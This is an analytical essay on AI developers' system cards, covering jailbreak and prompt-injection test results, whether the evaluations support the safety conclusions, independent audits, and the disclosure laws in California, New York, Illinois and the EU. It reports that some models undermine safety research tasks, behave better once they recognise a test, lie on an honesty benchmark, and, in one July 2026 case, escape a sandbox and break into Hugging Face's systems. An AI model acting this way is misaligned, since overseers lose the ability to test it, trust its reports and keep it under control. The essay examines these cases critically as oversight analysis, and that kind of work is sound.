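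Anthropic tests its more capable models more thoroughly. For biological and chemical weapons risks, it ran only automated tests on the small Claude Haiku 5.5, and explained in its Transparency Hub that Haiku wasn't at the frontier. For more capable models, it also runs tests with human experts and participants. This is a sensible use of limited time, and Anthropic stated its reason, which OpenAI initially didn't do for GPT-5.4 Pro.

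METR tested Opus 5.5 only on AI research, so it didn't independently check Anthropic's conclusions about biological risks or test for jailbreaks. Anthropic's launch post also names Frontier Design as an outside tester.

### Jailbreaks

SpaceXAI reports three jailbreak results for Grok 4.6, all with its production safeguards on.

| Attacks | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Known and newly discovered jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
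| StrongREJECT | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Long conversations and tasks | – | 1.0% |

The figures are the share of attacks in which the model gave help it should have refused. SpaceXAI doesn't state how many attacks it tried, but a rate of 0.04% would require more than 2,000 if it is a simple proportion. The StrongREJECT rise from 1.5% to 3.9% is harder to assess, because it could plausibly be due to chance with 300 attempts per model but almost certainly not with 3,000. SpaceXAI reports the increase but doesn't discuss it or give a rate that would have delayed the release.

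These results may also not apply fully to every available version of Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI writes that it adds filters for biological and chemical weapons on "some deployment surfaces", meaning some of the apps and services through which it offers the model. If the tests included those filters, versions without them may have weaker protection than the tests measured.

Meta also used a version of StrongREJECT, and reported a success rate of 0.5% for Muse Spark 1.1. The rate for Grok 4.6 was eight times as high, but the two can't be compared directly because Meta named version 2 of the test, SpaceXAI named no version, and the companies may have used different attacks. Meta's two figures for the original Muse Spark, 44.6% and 25.2%, suggest how much such choices can affect the rate. A developer can also get a lower rate by including more weak attacks.

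Anthropic's summary of its cyber tests reports no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak for Opus 5.5, though testers may still have found any number of less serious ones. Because the statement appears in the summary of the cyber tests, it isn't evidence about the biological safeguards. Its value also depends on how long and how skilfully people searched. A severity rating does have an advantage over a success rate, because one reliable way to get dangerous instructions matters more than many ways to make a model swear.

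Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for reporting plainly that jailbreak resistance had worsened in GPT-6.2, and described the problem as partly mitigated. The GPT-6 Astra card included separate tests with fixed prompts and with multi-turn conversations.

### Different rules for counting failures

Companies also disagree about which answers count as failures. In SpaceXAI's HackerBench, models should refuse harmful requests and some dual-use ones. Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of these requests, while three models from OpenAI and Anthropic complied with between 22.8% and 35.7%. But Anthropic treats many dual-use security requests as legitimate. One of its tests includes 61 sensitive but permitted tasks, such as checking a website for weaknesses, and helping with them counts as a success. The same answer could therefore improve a model's score in Anthropic's card and worsen it in SpaceXAI's.

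Anthropic gives refusal rates for clearly harmful tasks separately, which makes them easier to interpret. With its extra product safeguards off, Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% of 61 harmful coding requests, each run ten times, and 79.5% of 112 harmful tasks on a computer. These tests cover ordinary misuse, not jailbreaks or biology, but they show that a card can report the number of tasks and whether safeguards were on in very little space.

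The number of attempts an attacker gets also changes the result. Anthropic measures attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads, using a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan and the British and American government testers. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 7.1% of the time against Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% of the time against Opus 5.5. If the attempts were independent, Haiku's failure rate per attempt would be about 0.5%, because 1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁵ is roughly 7%. A company could truthfully advertise either number, but Anthropic reports results for 1, 10 and 15 attempts, so readers can see how the success rate rises as an attacker keeps trying.

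The Gray Swan benchmark also includes models from other developers, which makes it a better basis for comparison than success rates from separate cards. However, Anthropic's models ran without their extra protections, and three Chinese models were not tested on operating a computer through its screen. A fair ranking would have to compare the models on the same tasks and show which protections each one had.

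## Do the cards' results support their safety conclusions?

The cards' results often don't support their safety conclusions, even where those conclusions were probably right. A developer can describe a test in full and still not explain why the score means the model is safe to release. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, criticized OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for this in June 2025. Reviewers with much better access have since found similar gaps in Anthropic's longer risk reports.

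### The missing premise

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) reviews what the three companies had published on biological weapons and hacking. Its clearest case is OpenAI's card for o3. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, the ability that defines its High threshold. The card reports four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI placed o3 below High even though the model matched or clearly beat human experts on three of the tests and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI thought the test was approaching its ceiling.

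The argument seems to be this:

1. o3 matches or beats human experts on three of the tests and comes near the ceiling of the fourth.
2. A model is at High only if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.
3. A model with scores like o3's can't yet give novices that help.
4. Therefore, o3 is below High.

OpenAI supplied the first two steps, but the argument depends on the third, which OpenAI neither stated nor defended. The third step may well be true, since making a pathogen takes equipment, materials and practical skill, none of which a written test measures. But if so, the four tests were the wrong evidence to rely on for reassurance, and OpenAI needed other evidence, such as a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without the model.

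A low score on such a knowledge test is stronger evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous model would match the experts 95% of the time and a harmless one 60% of the time. An expert-level score would then multiply the odds of danger by about 1.6 (0.95/0.60), so it is weak evidence of danger and no evidence of safety. A score below the experts would divide those odds by eight (0.40/0.05). Developers can therefore use knowledge tests to support a claim that a weak model is safe, but they lose this evidence as models improve and match the experts.

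None of the three companies seems to have published a reply. Their best reply would probably be that release decisions depend on expert judgement of all the evidence, and that a fixed pass mark would give a false impression of precision. Anthropic's experience with Claude 3 offers some support, because the model scored above one pass mark for hacking and the experts who read the transcripts had good reason not to worry. But Stein-Perlman wanted companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, which doesn't require an automatic rule. He thought this should be easy, unlike better elicitation or real accountability.

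The hacking results had the same fault. OpenAI wrote that its models couldn't "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level challenges, although deep research had solved 70% of them. It didn't define "sufficiently". Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks. Sonnet 3.7 had passed two of the three, yet Anthropic ruled out dangerous ability in Opus 4. Stein-Perlman criticized Google less because its hacking scores were low enough to suggest safety even without a stated threshold.

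He also objected to arguments by comparison. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. But Anthropic thought Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities, and a weaker model could still have them. Anthropic's later comparison of Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1 is better, because Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below the CB-2 threshold. But if a developer clears each model because it differs only modestly from the last, small differences can add up until a model crosses a threshold.

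### Right conclusions on weak evidence

In some of the best-documented cases, the developer's safety conclusion was correct but its tests didn't support it. Stein-Perlman describes hacking tests that Meta ran with very poor elicitation. When other researchers repeated them more carefully, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Even so, Meta was right that the model wasn't dangerous.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is a more telling case, because a system card may leave the full argument to another document. In the report, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report with access to non-public material and judged that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion.

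Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's models were being used. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

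METR accepted the conclusion anyway. By the time of the review, METR had evaluated the model itself, and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed without that later evidence. Anthropic prepared changes to the report, and METR covered them in an updated review. Evidence that arrives after release can show that a developer's decision was right, but a card is supposed to justify the decision using what the developer knew at the time.

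### The CAISS analysis of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, examined how Anthropic presented its results in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Simula's summary, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the researchers assessed how transparent and verifiable the card was and compared it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models. Users couldn't have checked the results when Simula published the summary, because Anthropic had shut down both models worldwide to comply with a US export-control order.

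CAISS concluded that the card overstated how far outsiders could verify it. Several of the strongest benchmark results depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public API doesn't offer. An outsider who got a lower score therefore couldn't tell whether Anthropic had exaggerated its result or had used more computing power.

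CAISS also thinks the card understated how much safety had worsened. The UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, that is, to work against attempts to test its behavior. Protection against hidden instructions and the handling of self-harm had also worsened. Anthropic disclosed all of this, but "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", as Simula puts it. Simula doesn't give the rates behind the sevenfold increase, so its account doesn't show how serious that problem is.

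CAISS found two other faults that seemed specific to Anthropic. The company had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. It had also added, without explicitly telling users, a background security measure that reduces performance on advanced tasks. This could mislead testers as well as customers, because someone evaluating the public product might attribute the reduced performance to the model itself.

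CAISS did not find OpenAI's and Google's cards better overall. It found similar limits on reproducing the results in them, and comparable safety regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Anthropic gave more information than either company about contamination and about how its models compared with rivals'. CAISS's analysis of what Anthropic's card emphasizes is persuasive. It is also good evidence that Anthropic did not hide the regressions, since CAISS found them in the card.

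### Models that recognise a test

A longer card doesn't help if the model can tell when it is being tested, because the model may then behave better than it would in ordinary use or conceal an ability. Anthropic looked for signs of such awareness in its Sonnet 4.5 card. In a March review of Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) said that such awareness might weaken the company's alignment assessment. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its case on misalignment that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

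Suppose a model recognizes 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real. Testers would then see misbehavior in about 0.5% of their scenarios. In 2,000 scenarios, roughly the number in Anthropic's automated audit of Opus 5.5, they would expect ten cases, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 0.9%. The true rate of 5% is far above that interval. Running 20,000 scenarios would narrow the interval, but it would still be centered near 0.5%.

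Developers can get some evidence without this weakness by monitoring real use. When Anthropic monitored how its staff used Mythos 5.1, the model was doing actual work, which was less likely to look like a test. But ordinary work seldom gives a model the chance to do something catastrophic, which is why testers build artificial scenarios.

### The developer's choice of evidence

Developers also choose which tests to run, how to score them and which results to publish. According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of automated AI research, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. When Anthropic reported on Claude Sonnet 3.7, it wrote that one set of laboratory biology tests was saturated and could no longer rule out dangerous ability. It didn't repeat this warning in the Claude 4 card, so anyone who read only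 that card would have given the results more weight than Anthropic had a few months earlier.

Sometimes a card omits a problem because the developer hasn't found it yet. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic retroactively revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after finding an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. Any card Anthropic published before finding the gap could not have mentioned it.

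### What METR saw behind the August risk report

In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A factor of two matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly due to AI.

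METR read the private version of the report and had access to other internal data between August and October. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

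In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR disagreed with Anthropic about the pace of research and the early warning threshold tied to it, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

METR's own estimate is uncertain. Most of the team thought that by October, Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. The main statistical analysis gave 1.9, and other assumptions about test difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. With so much uncertainty, "not yet" was too definite, although these ranges don't prove that Anthropic had crossed the threshold in July. Part of the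 gap may come from different definitions, since Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes Anthropic as comparing its pace with what it would be without AI, while METR compared it with an earlier period.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, less than three months after the August report, the company said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones.

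A card would have been a poor place to find any of this, because some of the most informative data came from models Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's Haiku card, to about 1.9 when the newer internal models are included. Outside evidence in a card can also be old. METR (2026) supplied observations dated 23 September for the Claude Mythos 5.2 card. When it published them on its own site on 9 November, it added a note referring readers to its newer and better-informed assessment.

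The newer assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers again get a conclusion without much of the evidence for it, and have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. They have some reason to, because METR takes no payment for its assessments and had the right to disclose whether a redaction affected its findings. But METR accepts free model access from the companies it evaluates and can't do this kind of work without their cooperation.

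### When is secrecy justified?

The best reason for withholding detail is that it could help someone misuse the model, for example by revealing which steps of an attack the model handles well or which prompts defeat its safeguards. This reason applies to the specific findings of a biological red team, but not to the number of questions in a test, the human baseline or the result that would have stopped the release. A stated threshold might show an attacker which model comes closest to being useful, but the scores already show that.

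Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, defended the redactions in METR's assessment, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. According to Brinsa, he acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. If rapid AI progress is dangerous, keeping methods from competitors may benefit the public too, but it also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more. The need to protect methods doesn't explain why the August report's public wording was more confident than its private wording, because admitting that the factor might exceed two would have given rivals almost nothing to copy.

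Contamination is a good reason to keep most test questions private, and detailed descriptions of tests may teach later models what a test looks like. But a developer can publish one sample question, as Reed and colleagues suggest, and then retire it.

### Audits and audit cards

Someone other than the developer can examine evidence that has to stay confidential. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publication alone can't justify trust in the most capable systems, because many details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. They want independent auditors to get deep access to non-public information and publish their conclusions, much as financial auditors do. Some of the contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might carry out such audits, so they have a stake in the proposal.

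Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest, AAL-1, matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more internal information and depend less on the company's word. The top two levels aren't yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. They also want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, which would help with a dated summary like the one for Mythos 5.2.

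An audit's value depends on the auditor's access and independence, and *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard way to report both. An audit card would describe who the auditors are, what they examined, their methods, their resources, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Most of the evaluation reports the paper examined left out the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and level and type of access.

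Three METR reviews of Anthropic's work, published within three weeks, show how much such details can vary even when the evaluator and company are the same. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

| Review | What METR worked from | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment section of the August report, 20 October | The internal version of the report only | Could redact it or veto publication; made no redactions |
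| AI research section of the August report, 5 November | The private report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information |
| Summary for the Mythos 5.2 card, 9 November | API access, a questionnaire and a researcher interview | Could review and edit; METR approved the final text |

METR's November review of the August report drew on far more evidence than its other two reviews, but someone who knew only that METR had reviewed all three would probably give the reviews equal weight. Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept all their conclusions. But Anthropic also had a veto, and if it had used it, the public might never have learned that the review existed.

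## What does the law now require developers to publish?

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the developers of the largest AI models to publish a report on each new model by the day they release it. A system card can serve as that report. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027, and the European Union has had the power to fine developers under its own rules since August 2026. OpenAI and Google published most of their cards on time in 2026, but both had started doing so before California's law took effect. xAI seems to have been late twice since then.

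### What California requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and the training of any earlier model that the developer built on. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, needed about 8 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

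Developers have extra duties if their revenue, together with that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| | All frontier developers | Those above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Website, contact method, release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | No | Yes |
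| How far outside evaluators were involved | No | Yes |
| Other steps taken under the safety framework | No | Yes |
| A published safety framework, which the developer must follow | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. A developer could therefore comply without covering child safety, self-harm and bias, which take up many pages of the longer cards.

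SB 53 also doesn't specify how detailed the summaries must be. It encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices but doesn't require them to. Google's short account of its framework tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro would probably be enough to comply. A card could comply and still lack most of the details in the STREAM checklist.

The law is much stricter about timing. A developer must publish the report before or when it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party for use. This includes previews and expensive subscriptions. For a model above the threshold, OpenAI could no longer give deep research to Pro subscribers 23 days before publishing the card, and Google could no longer justify publishing late by arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was only a preview. The law exempts only access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so a company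 can still give testers such as METR access to an unreleased model.

SB 53 is weaker on updates. It requires a new report only for a new model or a "substantially modified" version, and large developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial. OpenAI could argue that GPT-5.4 Pro was the same model as GPT-5.4 Thinking with more computing power, and the law doesn't clearly rule that out.

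Developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This improves on the voluntary promises, under which readers often couldn't tell that anything was missing.

Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A smaller frontier developer that publishes nothing breaks the law but faces no fine under it, because the penalty clause applies only to large developers. Legislators had weakened the bill shortly before passing it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped a requirement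 for independent audits starting in 2030.

### Did Grok 4.5's six-day delay break the law?

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026 and dated its card 14 July. SB 53 has no grace period, so the delay was a breach if SpaceXAI is a large developer, the model was above the threshold, and the company had published no other document that met the requirements by 8 July.

SpaceXAI is almost certainly a large developer, since SpaceX's revenue counts towards the total. The release also clearly counts as deployment, because SpaceXAI writes in the card that the model is available to Cursor users on every plan. Cursor helped train the model, and giving it access for that purpose would have been exempt. SpaceXAI also calls Grok 4.5 the first release of a new family of models, so it could hardly call this a minor update.

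Grok 4.5's card doesn't give the amount of computing power used in training. Quartz (2026) reported that the training ran on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips. If 20,000 chips each sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would pass the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. Grok 4.5 was therefore probably above the threshold, but a shorter run or less efficient use of the chips could have kept it below.

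It is also unknown whether SpaceXAI posted anything else on launch day. The required report doesn't have to be a system card. A page with the basic facts and a few paragraphs on risk might have been enough, and journalists looking for a card could have missed it.

Even the card of 14 July may not satisfy the law by itself. It omits the model's release date, the languages the model supports and the name of SpaceXAI's safety framework. It names outside companies that ran coding and office benchmarks, but doesn't state whether anyone outside SpaceXAI assessed catastrophic risks. SpaceXAI may have published some of this information elsewhere.

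If both unknowns went against SpaceXAI, it would have broken the law, and a court would set a penalty of up to $1 million based on the severity of the violation. SB 53 doesn't specify whether each late day is a separate violation. Grok 4.20 may be a more serious case, because its card was more than five weeks late and the law was already in force when the model's beta reportedly began, but its training compute is also unknown.

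Google could face a similar question about Gemini 4 Argon, because organisations that defend computer networks received the model up to 13 days before Google published the card. Google might reply that these organisations were evaluating the model, but that would be hard to argue if they were mainly using it to protect their own systems.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are modelled on California's law, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The main addition for readers of system cards is an annual independent audit, which Illinois will require of large frontier developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster. California relies on the developer's own account unless the Attorney General investigates. An auditor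 could check whether a card's conclusions match the evidence behind them, if given access to that evidence.

The EU's AI Act has put duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission published a code of practice that July as one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but the duties apply either way. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", which the EU presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

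A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to send a report on each such model to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator, before putting the model on the European market. The report must cover the company's risk assessment and its safeguards. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the report must also describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop other models. The company has to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. As a result, the EU's rules may give the public less information than a good system card does, though they give the regulator more.

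OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Cohere and IBM signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to comply with the AI Act, but it has to demonstrate its compliance in some other way.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from a company, test its models, order it to withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, compared with California's $1 million.

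Developers must also publish a summary of their training data on an official form, whether or not they signed the code. On the day enforcement began, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that GPT-5.6 Luna had a summary and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol did not. AIAL also found that none of the summaries mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training.

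The form does provide some information that the cards lack. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), updated for Grok 4.6, states that the company trained on posts and videos from X, on its users' conversations with Grok, and on material written by Grok 4.3. The Grok 4.5 card describes the same data only as public, internally generated or properly licensed. But the form gives amounts in broad ranges. SpaceXAI ticked the highest range for text, "more than 10 trillion tokens", which is too vague to show whether the model passed California's threshold.

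### Are cards more punctual now?

| Developer | Releases in 2025 | Releases in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Deep research: 23 days late. GPT-4.1: no card | GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra: on time. GPT-5.4 Pro: no card of its own |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 22 days late. Gemini 3 Pro: on time | Gemini 3.1 Pro: apparently on time. Gemini 4 Argon: on time for the public |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: on time | Claude Opus 5.5: on time |
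| xAI | Grok 3: no card known. Grok 4: 42 days late. Grok 4.1: apparently on time | Grok 4.20: 38 to 65 days late. Grok 4.5: 6 days late. Grok 4.6: on time by the printed date |
| Meta | Llama 4: on time | Muse Spark: 20 days late by the printed date, which may be that of a revision. Muse Spark 1.1: on time |

The long delays at OpenAI and Google have largely ended, but SB 53 taking effect doesn't fully explain the change. Google was already on time with Gemini 3 Pro, six weeks before the law took effect. It may have been preparing for the law, which Governor Newsom had signed on 29 September, or responding to criticism of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The EU's duties, which began in August 2025, may also have contributed. The law had little to change at Anthropic, which was already punctual.

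xAI did worse immediately after the law took effect than just before. A legal deadline evidently wasn't enough to make the company punctual, at least while nobody had enforced it.

The best evidence that the law had an effect is how OpenAI handled restricted releases. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra had cards from the first day of limited access, as SB 53 requires for a covered model, while deep research did not. Other pressures could also explain the timing, because both models raised serious concerns about hacking and the US government was closely involved in the release of GPT-5.6. But a company acting only to avoid bad publicity would have had less reason to publish the cards on exactly that day.

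Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that, judging by the timing, users of an updated Deep Think seem to have had an unannounced new model for seven days before Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a card. During that week, Google pointed to its evaluation of the previous model. Google said that it had run additional safety tests.

The law probably had less effect on what the cards contain. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills failed and that those that became law mirrored what the industry was already doing. Safety frameworks changed more. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, though some still lacked numerical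 thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes the decisions.

### Complaints and investigations

California seems not to have sued or fined anyone under SB 53 by early December 2026. In the best-known complaint, from February, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI had published that model's system card on time.

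OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cyberattacks, the first time it had given a model that rating. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages safety research, and found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had said in the card that these safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test of that ability. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had led public rankings for autonomous work.

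OpenAI's reading may be right, but a system card is a poor place to settle what a framework means. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI should have followed that procedure if the card relaxed the rule, though it only had to explain the rule if it had always meant it this way. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

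The duty to follow a framework could matter more than the duty to publish a card. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK honesty test. According to Model Republic, it released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a rate of 71.9%. xAI defended the release, and no law then required it to follow the rule. A large developer that did the same with a frontier model today would risk a penalty, but it could avoid that risk by adopting a vaguer rule.

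xAI has gone to court over another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argues that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak, in violation of the Constitution, according to Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. A developer could make similar arguments against SB 53. The trade-secrets argument would be weaker there, because SB 53 explicitly allows developers to redact them.

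### Models used only inside the company

SB 53 does not require developers to publish a report on a model they use only internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but these summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public. New York's law also provides for confidential quarterly summaries.

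This gap became obvious in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. One of them, more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, had no system card because it was unreleased. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI didn't have to report the incident to the state either, because SB 53 mostly limits reportable incidents to those that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but not when this happens in a test designed to bring out that behavior. KQED treats OpenAI's test as excluded for that reason. This is debatable, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception, but *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state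 agreed the incident fell below the reporting threshold.

The Attorney General opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of an inquiry into the incident, alongside wider monitoring of the industry's compliance with California laws. It doesn't accuse OpenAI of violating SB 53.

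Charnock and colleagues proposed in April 2026 what developers should disclose about such models. Their proposal covers any model that does work affecting the developer's own research or infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data or evaluating other models, even if customers can use it too. This definition is sensible because a public model may have far more access and freedom inside the company than any customer would give it.

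Their list covers the models' capabilities, their uses, the safeguards around them and the company's rules for staff. For companies unwilling to answer everything, Charnock and colleagues give priority to four questions:

- What worrying behavior does the company monitor for, and how will it respond?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
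- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is the most useful, because its answer is a number that outsiders could track over time. If the share fell from 90% to 20% in a year, they would know that the company was handing over control of its research to AI, whatever its benchmark scores. A company might object that the figure would show rivals how far it had automated its work and encourage them to speed up. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger with figures on computing power. They suggest giving sensitive details only to regulators or trusted outsiders and publishing a general summary.

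They prefer a regular report to a section in each system card, since a company may use a model internally for months without releasing anything. The report would appear every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changed significantly. This would add little work for large developers, which already prepare quarterly summaries for California and could publish redacted versions.

Outsiders would still have trouble checking these reports. Anthropic's public statement in August about the pace of its AI research was more definite than its private one, and the difference became known only because METR had access to both. Charnock and colleagues are therefore too optimistic in thinking that developers have little incentive to mislead. Part of their reasoning is that published frameworks create a written record that regulators can use against developers.
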